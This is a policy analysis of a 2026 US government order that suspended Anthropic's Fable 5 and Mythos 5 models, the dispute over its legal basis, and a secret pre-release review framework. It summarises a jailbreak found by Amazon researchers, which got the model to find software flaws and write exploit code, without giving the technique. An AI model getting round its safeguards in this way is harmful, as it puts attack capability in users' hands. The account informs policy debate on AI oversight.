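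On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Digital Today reported that the NSA reviewed the findings and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Sacks said officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic's side says officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Quartz (2026)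 reported that Trump had personally authorised it.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed to three earlier opinions in which the department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

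Commerce could answer that a rival can copy a model by training another one on the first model's replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unpersuasive. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

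### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick let approved partners use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic would coordinate with the government on future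 models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

None of the announced terms affected the two limits that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon. Officials wanted Fable to refuse more requests, and they got that along with more influence over later releases. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to list its shares, and investors would have worried that the government could shut off the company's best product in an afternoon.

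### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a "limited preview" for a small group of partners. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

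OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Commerce had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could expect a similar letter if it refused.

Officials now set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and say when the public may have it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in practice. He makes the argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and sets out the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Dean Ball, from the political right, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

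They are right about the effect. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than ordinary licensing, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

### Safety measure or reprisal?

Several kinds of evidence can help to tell a safety measure from a reprisal.

| Evidence | Points to safety | Points to reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The order follows new technical findings | The order follows criticism or a lawsuit |
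| Treatment of rivals | Equally capable models face the same limits | Rivals release such models freely |
| Criteria | Officials say which standard the model failed | Officials give no reasons, or change them |
| Breadth | The restriction matches the danger | The restriction goes well beyond it |
| Terms of restoration | The developer fixes the flaw | The developer makes an unrelated concession |

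The timing mostly supports the government's account. Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy's call and more than three months after the break with the Pentagon. During those months, the White House had been trying to repair relations.

The treatment of OpenAI also supports the government's case. An official had told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 was an early test of that statement, and officials did intervene. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought this settled whether they had singled out Anthropic, but it settles only part of the question because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked. Nobody knows whether they would have sent OpenAI the same letter if it had refused.

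The government's case is weakest on its criteria for suspending access. Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed that other models already offered these capabilities.

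Officials could reply that only the safeguards kept ordinary users from Mythos's full abilities, so a small flaw in them mattered more than a weaker model giving the same answer. That is a good reason to demand a quick repair but a weaker one to recall the model immediately, since Anthropic says the bypass never reached those abilities. The NSA may have found something worse, but its review is not public.

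The order was also oddly broad. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5, yet Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain the wider order, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the matter in its talks with the company. The order also left Americans legally free to use a model that officials believed anyone could jailbreak. That gap looks more like a result of officials using export law because it was the fastest power available than a sign of spite.

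The best evidence of reprisal is what officials told reporters. "They screwed us," one said to Axios in *They screwed us* (2026), adding that the officials who had wanted to give Anthropic a chance, despite its reputation as a "bad actor", were now having doubts. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". A White House official insisted that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". But hostility to Anthropic had already affected the government's model-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials connected the request with the feud, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

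The June order was probably both a safety measure and, to a lesser degree, a reprisal. Amazon's report caused alarm, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic responded more harshly than the known evidence justified. Anthropic would still have trouble winning a retaliation case over the order. Much of the officials' anger was about how the company had responded to a security warning, and they could argue that they would have treated any developer that kept such a model on sale the same way. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, officials had put their complaints about Anthropic's public statements in writing.

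### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, then told a handful of companies it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Protect Democracy sued for the documents. A White House spokesperson said the fact that the documents were unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*.

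On 30 October the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of them was the seven-page framework itself, for which officials claimed exemptions including those for classified material and internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations is a strange one to claim for a finished policy that officials have already explained to companies.

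Outsiders cannot check whether officials treat developers equally. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI used to publish its own assessments of models, but in June officials told it to stop while they carried out the order. Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", but one developer's satisfaction doesn't show that others would get the same treatment.

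Some of this secrecy is sensible, because detailed test results could help an attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that officials could withhold those results and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it.

### Why someone may need the power to stop a release

A voluntary system fails if the developer of a dangerous model declines to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned. Developers are also poor judges of their own products. Anthropic may have been right that the jailbreak was minor, but it stood to lose a lot of money if it concluded otherwise. Withdrawing a model does not undo the damage once criminals have used it to break into a hospital's computers, so officials sometimes have to act before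 they are certain.

Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, and thinks another administration might have done the same to Mythos. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the classified benchmark as a foundation for mandatory review because it could measure when a model has become dangerous.

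The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had already warned that any such checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Suppose two developers submit equally capable models. One has accepted an "all lawful uses" clause for the military and the other has refused. Officials clear the first model in a week, then spend three months asking the second developer reasonable questions about its security, without ever mentioning the military contract. The second developer loses customers every week and may eventually drop its limits on military use. The government would then have removed a safety commitment without ever asking the developer to give it up, and rewarded the rival that accepted the clause.

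Public criteria and deadlines would make this harder, because officials would have to explain why similar models waited different lengths of time. They would also help officials who had acted in good faith. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested in June that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by publishing the threat, the required remedy and the likelihood that other models had the same problem.

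Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June directive could also make developers less open with the government about their models, Nolan reported.
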